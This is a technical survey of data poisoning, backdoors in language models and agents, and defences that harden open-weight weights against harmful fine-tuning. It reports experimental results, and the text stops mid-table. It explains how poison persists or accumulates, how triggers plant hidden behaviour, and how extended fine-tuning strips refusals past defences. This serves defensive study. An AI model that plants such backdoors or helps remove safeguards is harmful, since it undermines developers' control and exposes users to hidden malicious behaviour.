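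They trained 99 detectors on each of two malware collections, one sorted by family and one by type. On the family collection, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware kept for testing. Making mislabeled altered files 0.5% of the training data raised this attack success rate to 92.8%.

The usual test didn't reveal the problem because it uses the original test files, which don't include the altered malware. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, stayed at 0.996 out of a possible 1. It was still 0.991 when mislabelled files made up 20% of the training data.

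With correct labels, the same kind of files made the detectors more robust. On the family collection, adding them generally helped when at most 10% were mislabeled, but surprisingly, mislabeling 20% was enough to make the detectors less robust. On the type collection, there were still improvements with 20% mislabeled, and some at 30%. Its original detector missed 72.9% of the altered malware, so it probably had more to gain from mostly correct labels.

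More data helps only while the labels are good enough. On the type collection, adding more altered files further improved the detector when τ was low, but when τ was higher, adding more than a certain amount made the detector worse. A developer who generates hard samples in bulk should therefore independently check a sample of the labels before adding more.

The exact thresholds may not carry over to other systems. The detectors were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. The family collection also contained many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection, so the jump to 92.8% may be unusually large. Košťál and Jureček set the share of wrong labels themselves instead of having a second detector label the files. A real detector would probably make most of its mistakes on files altered in similar ways, so the new detector could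 learn a more consistent error.

Language models could have the same problem when another model scores their answers. If an attack gets past the defender and also fools the scoring model, training rewards the defender for failing. Where possible, it's safer to check the outcome directly, such as whether an agent sent the private file. Otherwise, if the retrained model labels or scores the next batch, its new mistakes enter the training data, and the share of wrong labels can grow from round to round.

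## Poison that arrives over many rounds of retraining

When a service keeps retraining on new data, an attacker can add a little poison in every round. Whether the doses add up depends on how much of each one is left when the next arrives. A running average is the simplest system in which to work this out. Suppose a program estimates a quantity by moving its estimate 1% of the way towards each new value:

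θₜ₊₁ = 0.99 θₜ + 0.01 zₜ

Here θₜ is the current estimate and zₜ is the next value. The clean values average 0, but each value has a 5% chance of coming from an attacker, who always sends 10. (The numbers are illustrative.) The values now average 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so an estimate that starts at 0 has an expected value after t steps of:

0.5 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ)

The expected error crosses 0.4 after 161 steps, then rises more slowly. It never reaches 0.6, however long the poisoning continues, because at 0.5 the clean values pull the estimate down as fast as the poison pushes it up. The error in a single run would fluctuate around 0.5 and sometimes pass 0.6. If the attacker stops, the expected error halves every 69 steps.

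The estimate's ceiling depends on the share and size of the poison, while the 1% step affects only how fast the estimate moves. With a 10% step, it would cross 0.4 after 16 steps and also recover about ten times faster. Poison also moves the estimate further when it arrives consecutively. A hundred poisoned values scattered over 2,000 steps bring the expected estimate to about 0.5, but a hundred in a row bring it to 6.3. Continued harmful fine-tuning of an open-weight model is like the second case, because no clean data arrives between the harmful examples.

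Neural networks have no such simple ceiling. In the running average, every clean value counteracts the poison, and a poisoned value adds the same amount whatever the current estimate is. In a network, the gradient on each example depends on the current parameters, so early poison can change the effect of later examples. Clean examples may not counteract a backdoor at all if none contains the trigger.

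### An attacker who watches the model learn

The attacker in the example sends the same value every time. A more capable one could watch the estimate and choose each value accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derived certificates against such attackers, meaning proven upper limits on the damage they can do. Their attacker sees everything the learner has done so far, replaces each data point with a fixed probability, and may send anything within an allowed set. If ℓ(θ) is the harm done when the estimate is θ, then the long-run average harm is at most:

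max over θ and z of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

Here z is the attacker's value, θ′ is the next estimate and E is the average over chance. The developer may choose any function λ, which scores how much future harm the current estimate makes possible. If the whole expression is at most C at every step, nearly all the λ terms cancel when the steps are added up over a long run, so the average harm is at most C.

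For the running average, suppose the harm is the estimate itself and λ(θ) = 100θ. The expected next score is 99θ + 0.05z, so the expression becomes 99θ + 0.05z + θ − 100θ = 0.05z. If the attacker can't send a value above 10, the expression is at most 0.5. The attacker therefore gains nothing by watching the estimate in this case, although watching it can help against other learners or with other measures of harm.

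A developer can lower the ceiling by adding a penalty that pulls the estimate towards 0 at each step. A penalty of strength σ lowers the ceiling to 0.5/(1 + σ). A penalty of 1 halves the ceiling to 0.25, but it would also turn a true average of 1 into an estimate of 0.5. Bose and colleagues choose such settings by weighing ordinary performance against the certificate on similar datasets.

In tests of linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit. In tests of a linear model that predicts people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, a poor choice of learning rate and penalty left the model much more exposed. The certificates don't cover deep networks, for which the maximum in the formula is much harder to compute.

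### Preparing a network for one bad update

An attack on a deep network shows what can happen without such a limit. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, used a long series of updates to make a network fragile, then broke it with one more. When a network trains on a batch S, its loss on a separate set of validation images V changes by about:

−β ∇L(V; θ) · ∇L(S; θ)

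Here β is the step size. The two gradients normally point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker uses the earlier updates to move the parameters to a place where the gradients point in opposite directions, while keeping accuracy within its normal range. Training on an ordinary clean batch then raises the loss.

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 steps and then poisoned the next 1,000. Accuracy was still 82.09% after those steps, but one update on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.66%. Without those 1,000 poisoned steps, a single poisoned update reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

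The damage grew with the number of preparatory steps. The table gives accuracy after the final update, for one strength of the attack.

| Preparatory steps | Final batch clean | Final batch poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 61.9% |
| 200 | 63.0% | 34.4% |
| 500 | 41.7% | 15.6% |

The effects of the doses clearly accumulated, although a developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen little change until the last step. Restoring the version from just before the collapse would still leave the developer with a fragile model. The 1,000 poisoned steps made up less than 5% of all the training, about the same share as in the running average, but they were consecutive.

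This attacker was unusually powerful. In a simulation of federated learning, the attacker replaced the participants' updates directly and knew both the network's parameters and which batch would come last. An attacker who could only alter training images did much less damage. With changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.1% in the final update. In another test, poisoning a tenth of the images in each batch instead of all of them roughly halved the drop in accuracy, from 12.0 percentage points to 6.2.

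Capping the length of every update also helped. Under the tightest cap, accuracy was 81.0% after the final update, but such a tight cap also slows ordinary learning.

### Limiting how long an attack can last

Another approach is to stop the doses from building up in a single model. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi proposed measuring attacks by their earliness and duration, and designed a defence that guarantees protection up to a given value of each. If an attacker plants poison from March to May and the developer collects data until December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three.

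Their defence trains a separate classifier on each month's data and lets the latest 24 vote. Suppose 18 of them give the right answer and six agree on a wrong one. An attack that lasts five months can corrupt at most five classifiers, so the right answer still wins by at least 13 votes to 11. This holds even if the attacker replaces all the data from those months. If each classifier instead trained on three months of data, with the months overlapping, an attacker could corrupt five of them in three months.

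Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers sorted into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates and tested each model on the following month's headlines. A single classifier trained on the latest month got 54.1% of headlines right. A vote among 24 classifiers lost little accuracy, and for a sizeable share of headlines it guaranteed the same answer despite attacks that had started up to about 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to about 6 to 9 months.

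The defence works best against a short, intense attack. An attacker who corrupts 13 of the 24 monthly classifiers can control the vote, though each month's poison has to be strong enough to corrupt that month's classifier without help from other months. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't falsify dates. All the classifiers used the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to turn headlines into numbers, so poison in RoBERTa's training data could affect every vote.

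Training on older data can also lower accuracy. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on twelve months of headlines instead of one month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59.0% to 25.6%. Its accuracy on travel, where the subject matter presumably changes less, rose from 52.3% to 62.3%.

### Why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share

In the running average, doubling the clean data roughly halves the ceiling. Souly and colleagues did not see this effect in pretraining. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, even though the largest model normally saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the usual amount of text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

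Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 in every setting by the end of training. The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. Clean text probably did little to oppose the backdoor because it didn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution of the poisoned documents.

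Fine-tuning gave similar results. For the Llama model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted this formula to the attack success rate, here the share of triggered requests that the model answered:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an 80% success rate requires 31 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, which shows how weak the effect of dilution was. Other formulas would fit the same results about as well, so extending this one to much larger datasets is unsafe.

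The learning rate mattered far more. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A smaller step only delays the poison's effect in the running average, but fine-tuning ends after a set number of examples, so a delay there can be enough to make the attack fail.

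Poison worked best when it was scattered through the Llama fine-tuning set. It mostly failed when placed only at the beginning, because the clean data that followed undid its effect. When placed at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough if the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect if it fell towards zero during training, as it does in many developers' schedules. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule therefore has a good reason to spread the poison out.

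### What later clean training removes

Clean training after the poisoning weakened these backdoors, but at very different speeds. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on five batches of poisoned text near the end of its 143,000-batch pretraining, then continued with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as long as the one before. The error in the running average, by contrast, halves at regular intervals.

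Training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German at phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this but kept much of its response to the real trigger. For a while, clean training could therefore make a still-working backdoor harder to discover.

This decline did not depend in any simple way on how the researchers mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean steps. They tested only three mixtures, too few to say which kind lasts longest.

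Clean fine-tuning was more effective. After 100,000 clean examples, the Llama backdoor's success rate was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Examples that directly opposed the hidden behaviour worked faster, though a real developer would have to guess what behaviour to oppose. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues used German questions with English answers. A hundred of these brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate below 30%, and 2,000 brought the Pythia model's close to zero.

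These results left open whether poison from pretraining could survive the full process that turns a model into an assistant or agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which it did. Zhang trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack worked better on larger models and still sometimes succeeded when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

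The design of the poison probably explains part of the difference. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, pretraining poison that states the hidden behaviour usually survives later training better than poison that gives examples of it. The attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a trigger that makes the backdoor's gradient similar in direction to the gradient for ordinary tasks, so clean fine-tuning is less likely to remove the backdoor.

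### When clean data makes the poison work

Clean data can have the opposite effect when it is mixed with the poison. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned digit classifier was one example, but their main experiment used language models and poison that looks harmless. They told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to always answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

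The copy trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The extra training steps can't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

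They suggest the same explanation as for the digits, that the clean examples settle which feature the hidden behaviour belongs to. Without them, the network tends to link German to the number task, which is more prominent than the name, and this has no effect on ordinary conversation. A simple regression model predicts that the network will show this fraction of the hidden behaviour when it sees the trigger:

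1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constant a is the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task, and c is the resistance to linking it to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a fraction of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the fraction can't exceed about 0.06, however much clean data there is.

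The experiments mostly agreed with this. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German disappeared. When they replaced only half of the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. The effect also appeared with visible poison. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 600 requests from Michael for a bird's name, each answered with a name long out of use. The model then gave Michael few answers that seemed to come from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, the share of such answers rose to 71.9%.

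However, a fixed number of poisoned samples is not always enough to plant a backdoor. Adding more clean data did weaken the backdoor when poison was so rare that an average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, in which a backdoor planted through human preference data failed when less than about 5% of that data was poisoned.

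A developer who retrains regularly can miss the poison by testing each new delivery of data separately. A model trained only on the suspicious lists would have passed a test for German. But in these experiments, the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training run. The digit classifier had already learned from clean digits, yet fine-tuning it on the poison alone had little effect, so clean data from an earlier round may not provide the necessary contrast. Clean data in a later round may instead erode the backdoor, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

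### Robustness that fades without an attacker

None of these poisoning experiments used adversarially trained models, so they don't measure how quickly repeated poisoning would wear down the robustness gained from adversarial training. Pang and colleagues attacked ordinary image classifiers. Souly and colleagues, like Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuned language models that had at most the usual safety training. The voting and certificate defences also used classifiers without adversarial training.

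There is some evidence that changes in the data can remove such robustness even without poisoning. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, studied three classifiers for hate speech. They attacked each one by swapping in synonyms, as TextFooler does, then retrained it on altered tweets from a dataset about irony. To imitate change over time, they attacked the retrained classifiers on two other sets of tweets, one about hate and one about offensive language. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after adversarial training.

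| Classifier | Irony | Hate | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.67% → 78.35% | 13.36% → 21.67% | 7.98% → 16.65% |
| RoBERTa | 14.94% → 70.11% | 11.98% → 18.89% | 6.84% → 12.92% |
| CNERG | 11.00% → 62.98% | 11.86% → 17.45% | 4.58% → 11.83% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by more than 50 points on the irony tweets, but only by 5 to 9 points on the others. If the tweets a service receives changed this much, it would lose most of the protection even without an attack on its training.

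The result probably overstates how much protection classifiers lose from month to month. Recognising irony and recognising hate are different tasks, so the change was much larger than a gradual shift in what people write about. Despite the paper's title, the description of the method also suggests that Omar and Mohaisen tested the hardened classifiers on new kinds of tweets without first training them further on clean ones. In that case, the classifiers had never learned to resist attacks on those tweets, so the result would not show forgetting.

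In either case, a developer who updates a hardened model should measure its robust accuracy on recent data after every update and generate new adversarial examples from that data. The hardening then depends on the data the service has just collected, including anything an attacker has added.

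## Hardening a model's weights against harmful fine-tuning

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, or weights, it can't screen an attacker's training data or repair the model. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats defences built in before release as the only ones that matter for open-weight models. Filters on requests and answers don't help, because attackers run the model on their own computers and can leave the filters out.

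Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, through OpenAI's own service, removed its refusals for less than $0.20. The consequences also grow as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards and found a wider gap in larger models.

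Developers can adapt adversarial training to this problem by searching for the worst change to the parameters instead of the worst change to an input:

min_θ max_(attack ∈ A) H(attack(θ))

Here θ is the released parameters, attack(θ) is the parameters after the attacker has fine-tuned them, and H is how harmful the resulting model is. A is the set of attacks the attacker has the resources to run, so the limit on those resources takes the place of ε. The inner search is difficult because every candidate attack is a whole training run. The methods below replace this search with something that takes less compute, such as a small change to the activations or a short simulated attack, and their protection depends on how well the replacement approximates a real attack.

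In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) count a defence as successful if making the model harmful takes more training steps than the attacker has the resources to run. The defence should also work against harmful examples that the defender didn't use. The model should keep its ordinary abilities and still learn harmless tasks well, since many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them.

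### Two aims and four templates

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fifteen methods, calls the first aim anchoring and the second self-destruction. Anchoring tries to keep the harmful loss, L_h, high during an attack. L_h is the model's average prediction loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, so it falls as the model learns to comply. Self-destruction lets L_h fall but tries to make the capability loss, L_c, rise at the same time. L_c is the model's average prediction loss on ordinary tasks.

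Twelve of the methods aim mainly at anchoring and three at self-destruction. Together they use only four kinds of loss, which the table shows in simplified form.

| Template | What the developer minimises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under bounded changes | max_(δ ∈ Δ) L_align(θ + δ) | Vaccine |
| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αN(θ) | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λP(θ′) | Booster, TAR, AntiDote, CTRAP |
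| Coupling | L_align(θ) + C(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

L_align is the usual loss for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. In the first row, δ is a change to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of changes allowed. N measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations on harmful text. θ′ denotes the parameters after a simulated attack, and P penalises whatever the defender doesn't want in them. C links progress on harmful tasks to losses on ordinary ones. The factors α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

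### Vaccine: withstanding small changes to the activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on partly harmful data changed its activations on the original safety examples. The change was larger when more of the data was harmful, and they think it is what breaks the refusals. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep giving safe answers while its activations are disturbed:

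min_θ max_‖δ‖≤ρ L_s(θ, δ)

L_s is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, δ is a change to the activations at every layer, and ρ limits its total size. Each update takes two passes through the model. The first finds the direction of change in the activations that raises the loss most, and the second trains the parameters with the activations moved by ρ in that direction. This is close to the fast gradient sign method, applied to the activations, and it doubles the training time.

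The original tests simulated a customer uploading 1,000 examples to a fine-tuning service. Most were film reviews to classify, and up to 20% were harmful. The service then trained Llama-2-7B on them for 20 passes, or 4,000 steps. The harmful score was the share of unseen malicious requests that the model answered unsafely. Vaccine lowered this score from 52.6% to 42.8% when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% when 20% was harmful.

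Vaccine had part of this advantage even without harmful data. When all of the customer's examples were harmless, the scores were 48.6% for ordinary safety training and 42.4% for Vaccine. Making 5% of the examples harmful raised the score by 4.0 points for ordinary training but only 0.4 for Vaccine, which is good evidence of resistance. Making 20% harmful raised it by 11.4 points for ordinary training and 14.2 for Vaccine, so the resistance had disappeared by that level.

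Vaccine relies on the attack not moving the activations much further than ρ. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning uploads with a large share of harmful data are less common because a provider could spot them more easily. But nobody screens the data of someone who has downloaded the model. Among related methods, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers, which saves memory, while SAM-unlearning and VAA disturb the weights.

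### RepNoise: removing what the attacker would build on

Refusal training may leave most of a model's harmful knowledge in place and merely steer around it, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings it back. Rosati and colleagues' method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information itself. Its loss has three parts:

L_c(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αN(θ)

The first part preserves ordinary abilities. The second has a minus sign, so training raises the harmful loss. In the third, N is the distance from the model's activations on harmful text to random noise. As N shrinks, the activations carry less information about the text, so later layers have less to build a harmful answer from.

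Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm, at three learning rates. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Vaccine clearly helped only against the weakest of these attacks. RepNoise lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about one point, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as before.

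Hardening depended on changing the early layers. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during hardening, the attacks succeeded as if there were no defence, whereas keeping layers 20 to 31 fixed made little difference. A method that changes only the last layers probably leaves the harmful information intact in earlier ones.

RepNoise relies on the attacker's data resembling the defender's. It still worked when the researchers left whole categories of harm out of the hardening and then attacked with them, but those examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. A different set of harmful questions could defeat it, and hardening on harmful questions didn't protect against training on toxic text. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data can also defeat the method.

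### Booster: simulating one step of the attack

The third template runs part of an attack during hardening. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step:

L_s(θ) + λ[L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − αg/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the harmful loss and α is the length of the simulated step. The bracketed term is how much one step of harmful training would reduce the harmful loss. If a step would cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6λ. Booster favors parameters where the same step would cut it only to, say, 2.9. The harmful loss doesn't have to start high, as long as it falls slowly.

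For each update, the program computes the gradient of the safety loss, then the gradient of the harmful loss before and after the simulated step. It then restores the original parameters and combines the three gradients. This takes about three times as long as ordinary safety training.

Booster hardened the model using 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 harmful ones, although 50 harmful ones were enough in a separate test. The standard attack then trained Llama-2-7B for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and Booster reduced the harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3%. Even in the original paper, this protection weakened considerably as the attack grew. Booster reduced the score from 61.7% to 25.5% when 200 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, and from 75.3% to 50.9% when the attack used 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful.

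Booster assumes that the first step of an attack is a good guide to the rest, but the harmful loss could be nearly flat close to the released parameters and steep a little further away. Booster is also sensitive to the length of the simulated step, α. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%, which is worse than with no defence.

### TAR: simulating a longer attack

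Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate attacks of 64 steps. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they first trained the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. They then repeated the following round 750 times:

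1. Copy the current parameters and choose one of six simulated attacks, which differ in their data and learning rate.
2. In the inner loop, fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At intervals during those steps, test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attack didn't use, and add up the gradients of a loss that is low when the safeguard still works.
4. In the outer loop, compute a second gradient, on harmless text, that preserves the model's predictions and activations there.
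5. Discard the copy and use both gradients to update the original parameters.

The gradients in step 3 come from the attacked copy, but step 5 applies them to the original, as if the attack had shifted the parameters by a fixed amount. PGD training takes a similar shortcut when it treats the altered image as fixed. An exact calculation would require tracing each parameter's effect through all 64 attack steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Even with the shortcut, 750 rounds involve 48,000 simulated attack steps.

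The choice of loss in step 3 made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this loss, the defence eventually held throughout the 64-step attack. When the training instead maximised the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss jump at the start of the attack, and the attacker quickly recovered.

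They tested the finished models with 24 to 26 attacks per subject, each 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, best other method after attacks | Unrelated subjects, no defence → TAR |
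|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR made models much more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the other methods did, but it also lowered their scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for models that people download for their general abilities.

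TAR did far less to preserve refusals than to suppress knowledge. After fine-tuning on 541 harmful conversations for ten passes, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Before the fine-tuning, TAR's rate was higher, at 31.4% against 14.7%.

Protection also depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that trained on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases, and accuracy on the biology questions recovered to 58.7%. Adding a two-phase attack to the inner loop reduced this to 29.7%. The final version was still weaker against some unfamiliar learning rates and against LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

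Tamirisa and colleagues compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues in this direction. The 64-step version consistently resisted a real attack for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps its resistance varied with the order of the attacker's data. A software fault initially hid this variation because the tests reused data orders from training.

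TAR assumes an attacker who uses methods like the simulated ones and stops after several hundred steps. Tamirisa and colleagues reason that nobody would spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining on an attack, since anyone with that budget could train their own model without safeguards. But an attacker could run far more than 500 steps for a tiny fraction of that cost.

AntiDote, a 2025 method by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, generates attacks instead of running harmful fine-tuning. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it produces harmful LoRA patches tailored to the model's activations and trains the model to withstand them. This resembles training a language model against an attacker model, except that the attacks are changes to weights instead of text. The method assumes that the generated patches resemble the changes real fine-tuning would make.

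### CTRAP: a trap one step away

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing harmful knowledge can't be enough, because a capable model will quickly learn it again. In their own test, RepNoise's advantage had gone after about 400 steps of harmful training. They therefore use the simulated step for self-destruction:

L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ′)

As in Booster, θ′ is the parameters after one step of harmful training. L_collapse is low when the model responds to ordinary conversation by repeating one fixed word, such as "error". Minimising the sum gives a model that works normally, but a step of harmful training pushes it towards this useless output. Harmless fine-tuning should move the parameters in other directions and so avoid triggering the collapse.

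The attacks trained the model for 20 passes on either 100 to 500 harmful examples or film reviews with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. Yi and colleagues report that their defence gave the best protection of the methods they compared, and that the model still performed normally on harmless tasks. The defence assumes that a real attack keeps moving the weights in roughly the direction of the simulated step. When the researchers mixed harmless examples with the harmful ones, the trap took effect more gradually.

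### SEAM and SDD: tying harmful learning to general ability

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, doesn't simulate an attack. It adds a term that makes harmful and ordinary training pull in opposite directions:

C(θ) = cos(g_h, g_c)

Here g_h is the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c that of the capability loss. The cosine is −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training on one set of data then raises the loss on another, as in the accumulative poisoning attack in the previous section, but here the damage hurts the attacker. If both gradients have length 1 and the step size is 0.1, a step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and, with a cosine of −1, raises the capability loss by 0.1.

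A short attack might succeed before it did much damage to the model. SEAM therefore also raises the model's loss on harmful examples before release, so that an attacker needs more steps, and trains the model on refusals. The hardening took 500 updates, with 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks left the model largely harmless, while attacks with high learning rates and a lot of data made it unusable.

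SEAM relies on the assumption that the gradients stay opposed as the attack proceeds. It trains them to be opposed at the released parameters, but each fine-tuning step moves the model away from those parameters.

*SDD* (2025) pursues the same aim through the choice of training data. Its method, Self-Degraded Defense, teaches the model to answer harmful requests fluently but irrelevantly, for example by responding to a question about explosives with advice on houseplants. An attacker has to undo this habit, and the paper reports that doing so markedly reduces the model's general ability. The reason is less obvious than with SEAM, since teaching a model to answer the question it was asked could instead improve its ability to follow instructions. SDD assumes that the attacker can't teach the model to give relevant answers to harmful requests without damaging that ability.

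All self-destruction methods also depend on the attacker needing a generally capable model. Someone who wants help with a complicated crime plausibly does need one, but someone mass-producing abusive messages may not care if the model loses other abilities, such as arithmetic.

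## How long weight hardening lasts as harmful fine-tuning continues

The weight-hardening methods in the previous section prepare a model for small disturbances or short simulated attacks, but the attacker decides how long the real attack lasts. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attack continues.

The researchers hardened four open-weight chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, applying six methods separately to each: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. They then attacked every hardened model by fine-tuning it on 9,000 harmful requests paired with answers that fulfilled them. Each attack used one of three learning rates and went through the set three times, which took 3,375 steps at eight examples per step. They ran 72 attacks on hardened models (six methods, four models, three rates) and 12 on the original models for comparison.

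Counting repeats, the attack used 27,000 harmful examples and no harmless data, compared with about 4,000 harmful examples in the harshest attack in Vaccine's own paper.

The researchers measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during each attack. For harmfulness, a judge model gave each answer to 1,000 new harmful requests a score from 0 to 1, based on how useful it was for the harmful purpose. Capability was the average share of correct answers on four general tests totaling 600 questions.

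### Six defences under a longer attack

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 attacks on hardened models, with rises from 0.022 to 0.520 and an average of 0.372. Some of these rises were too small to matter, so the comparison with undefended models is better evidence than the count. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, hardening made almost no difference by the end of the attacks. The six hardened models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

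Weight hardening often delayed the rise in harmfulness only briefly. In most of the attacks, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the fine-tuning data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

The clear exception was VAA on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But hardening had lowered the model's capability at release to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. The judge scored answers by how useful they were, so the hardened model may also have scored lower on harmfulness because it wrote worse answers.

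The table shows four of the attacks at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
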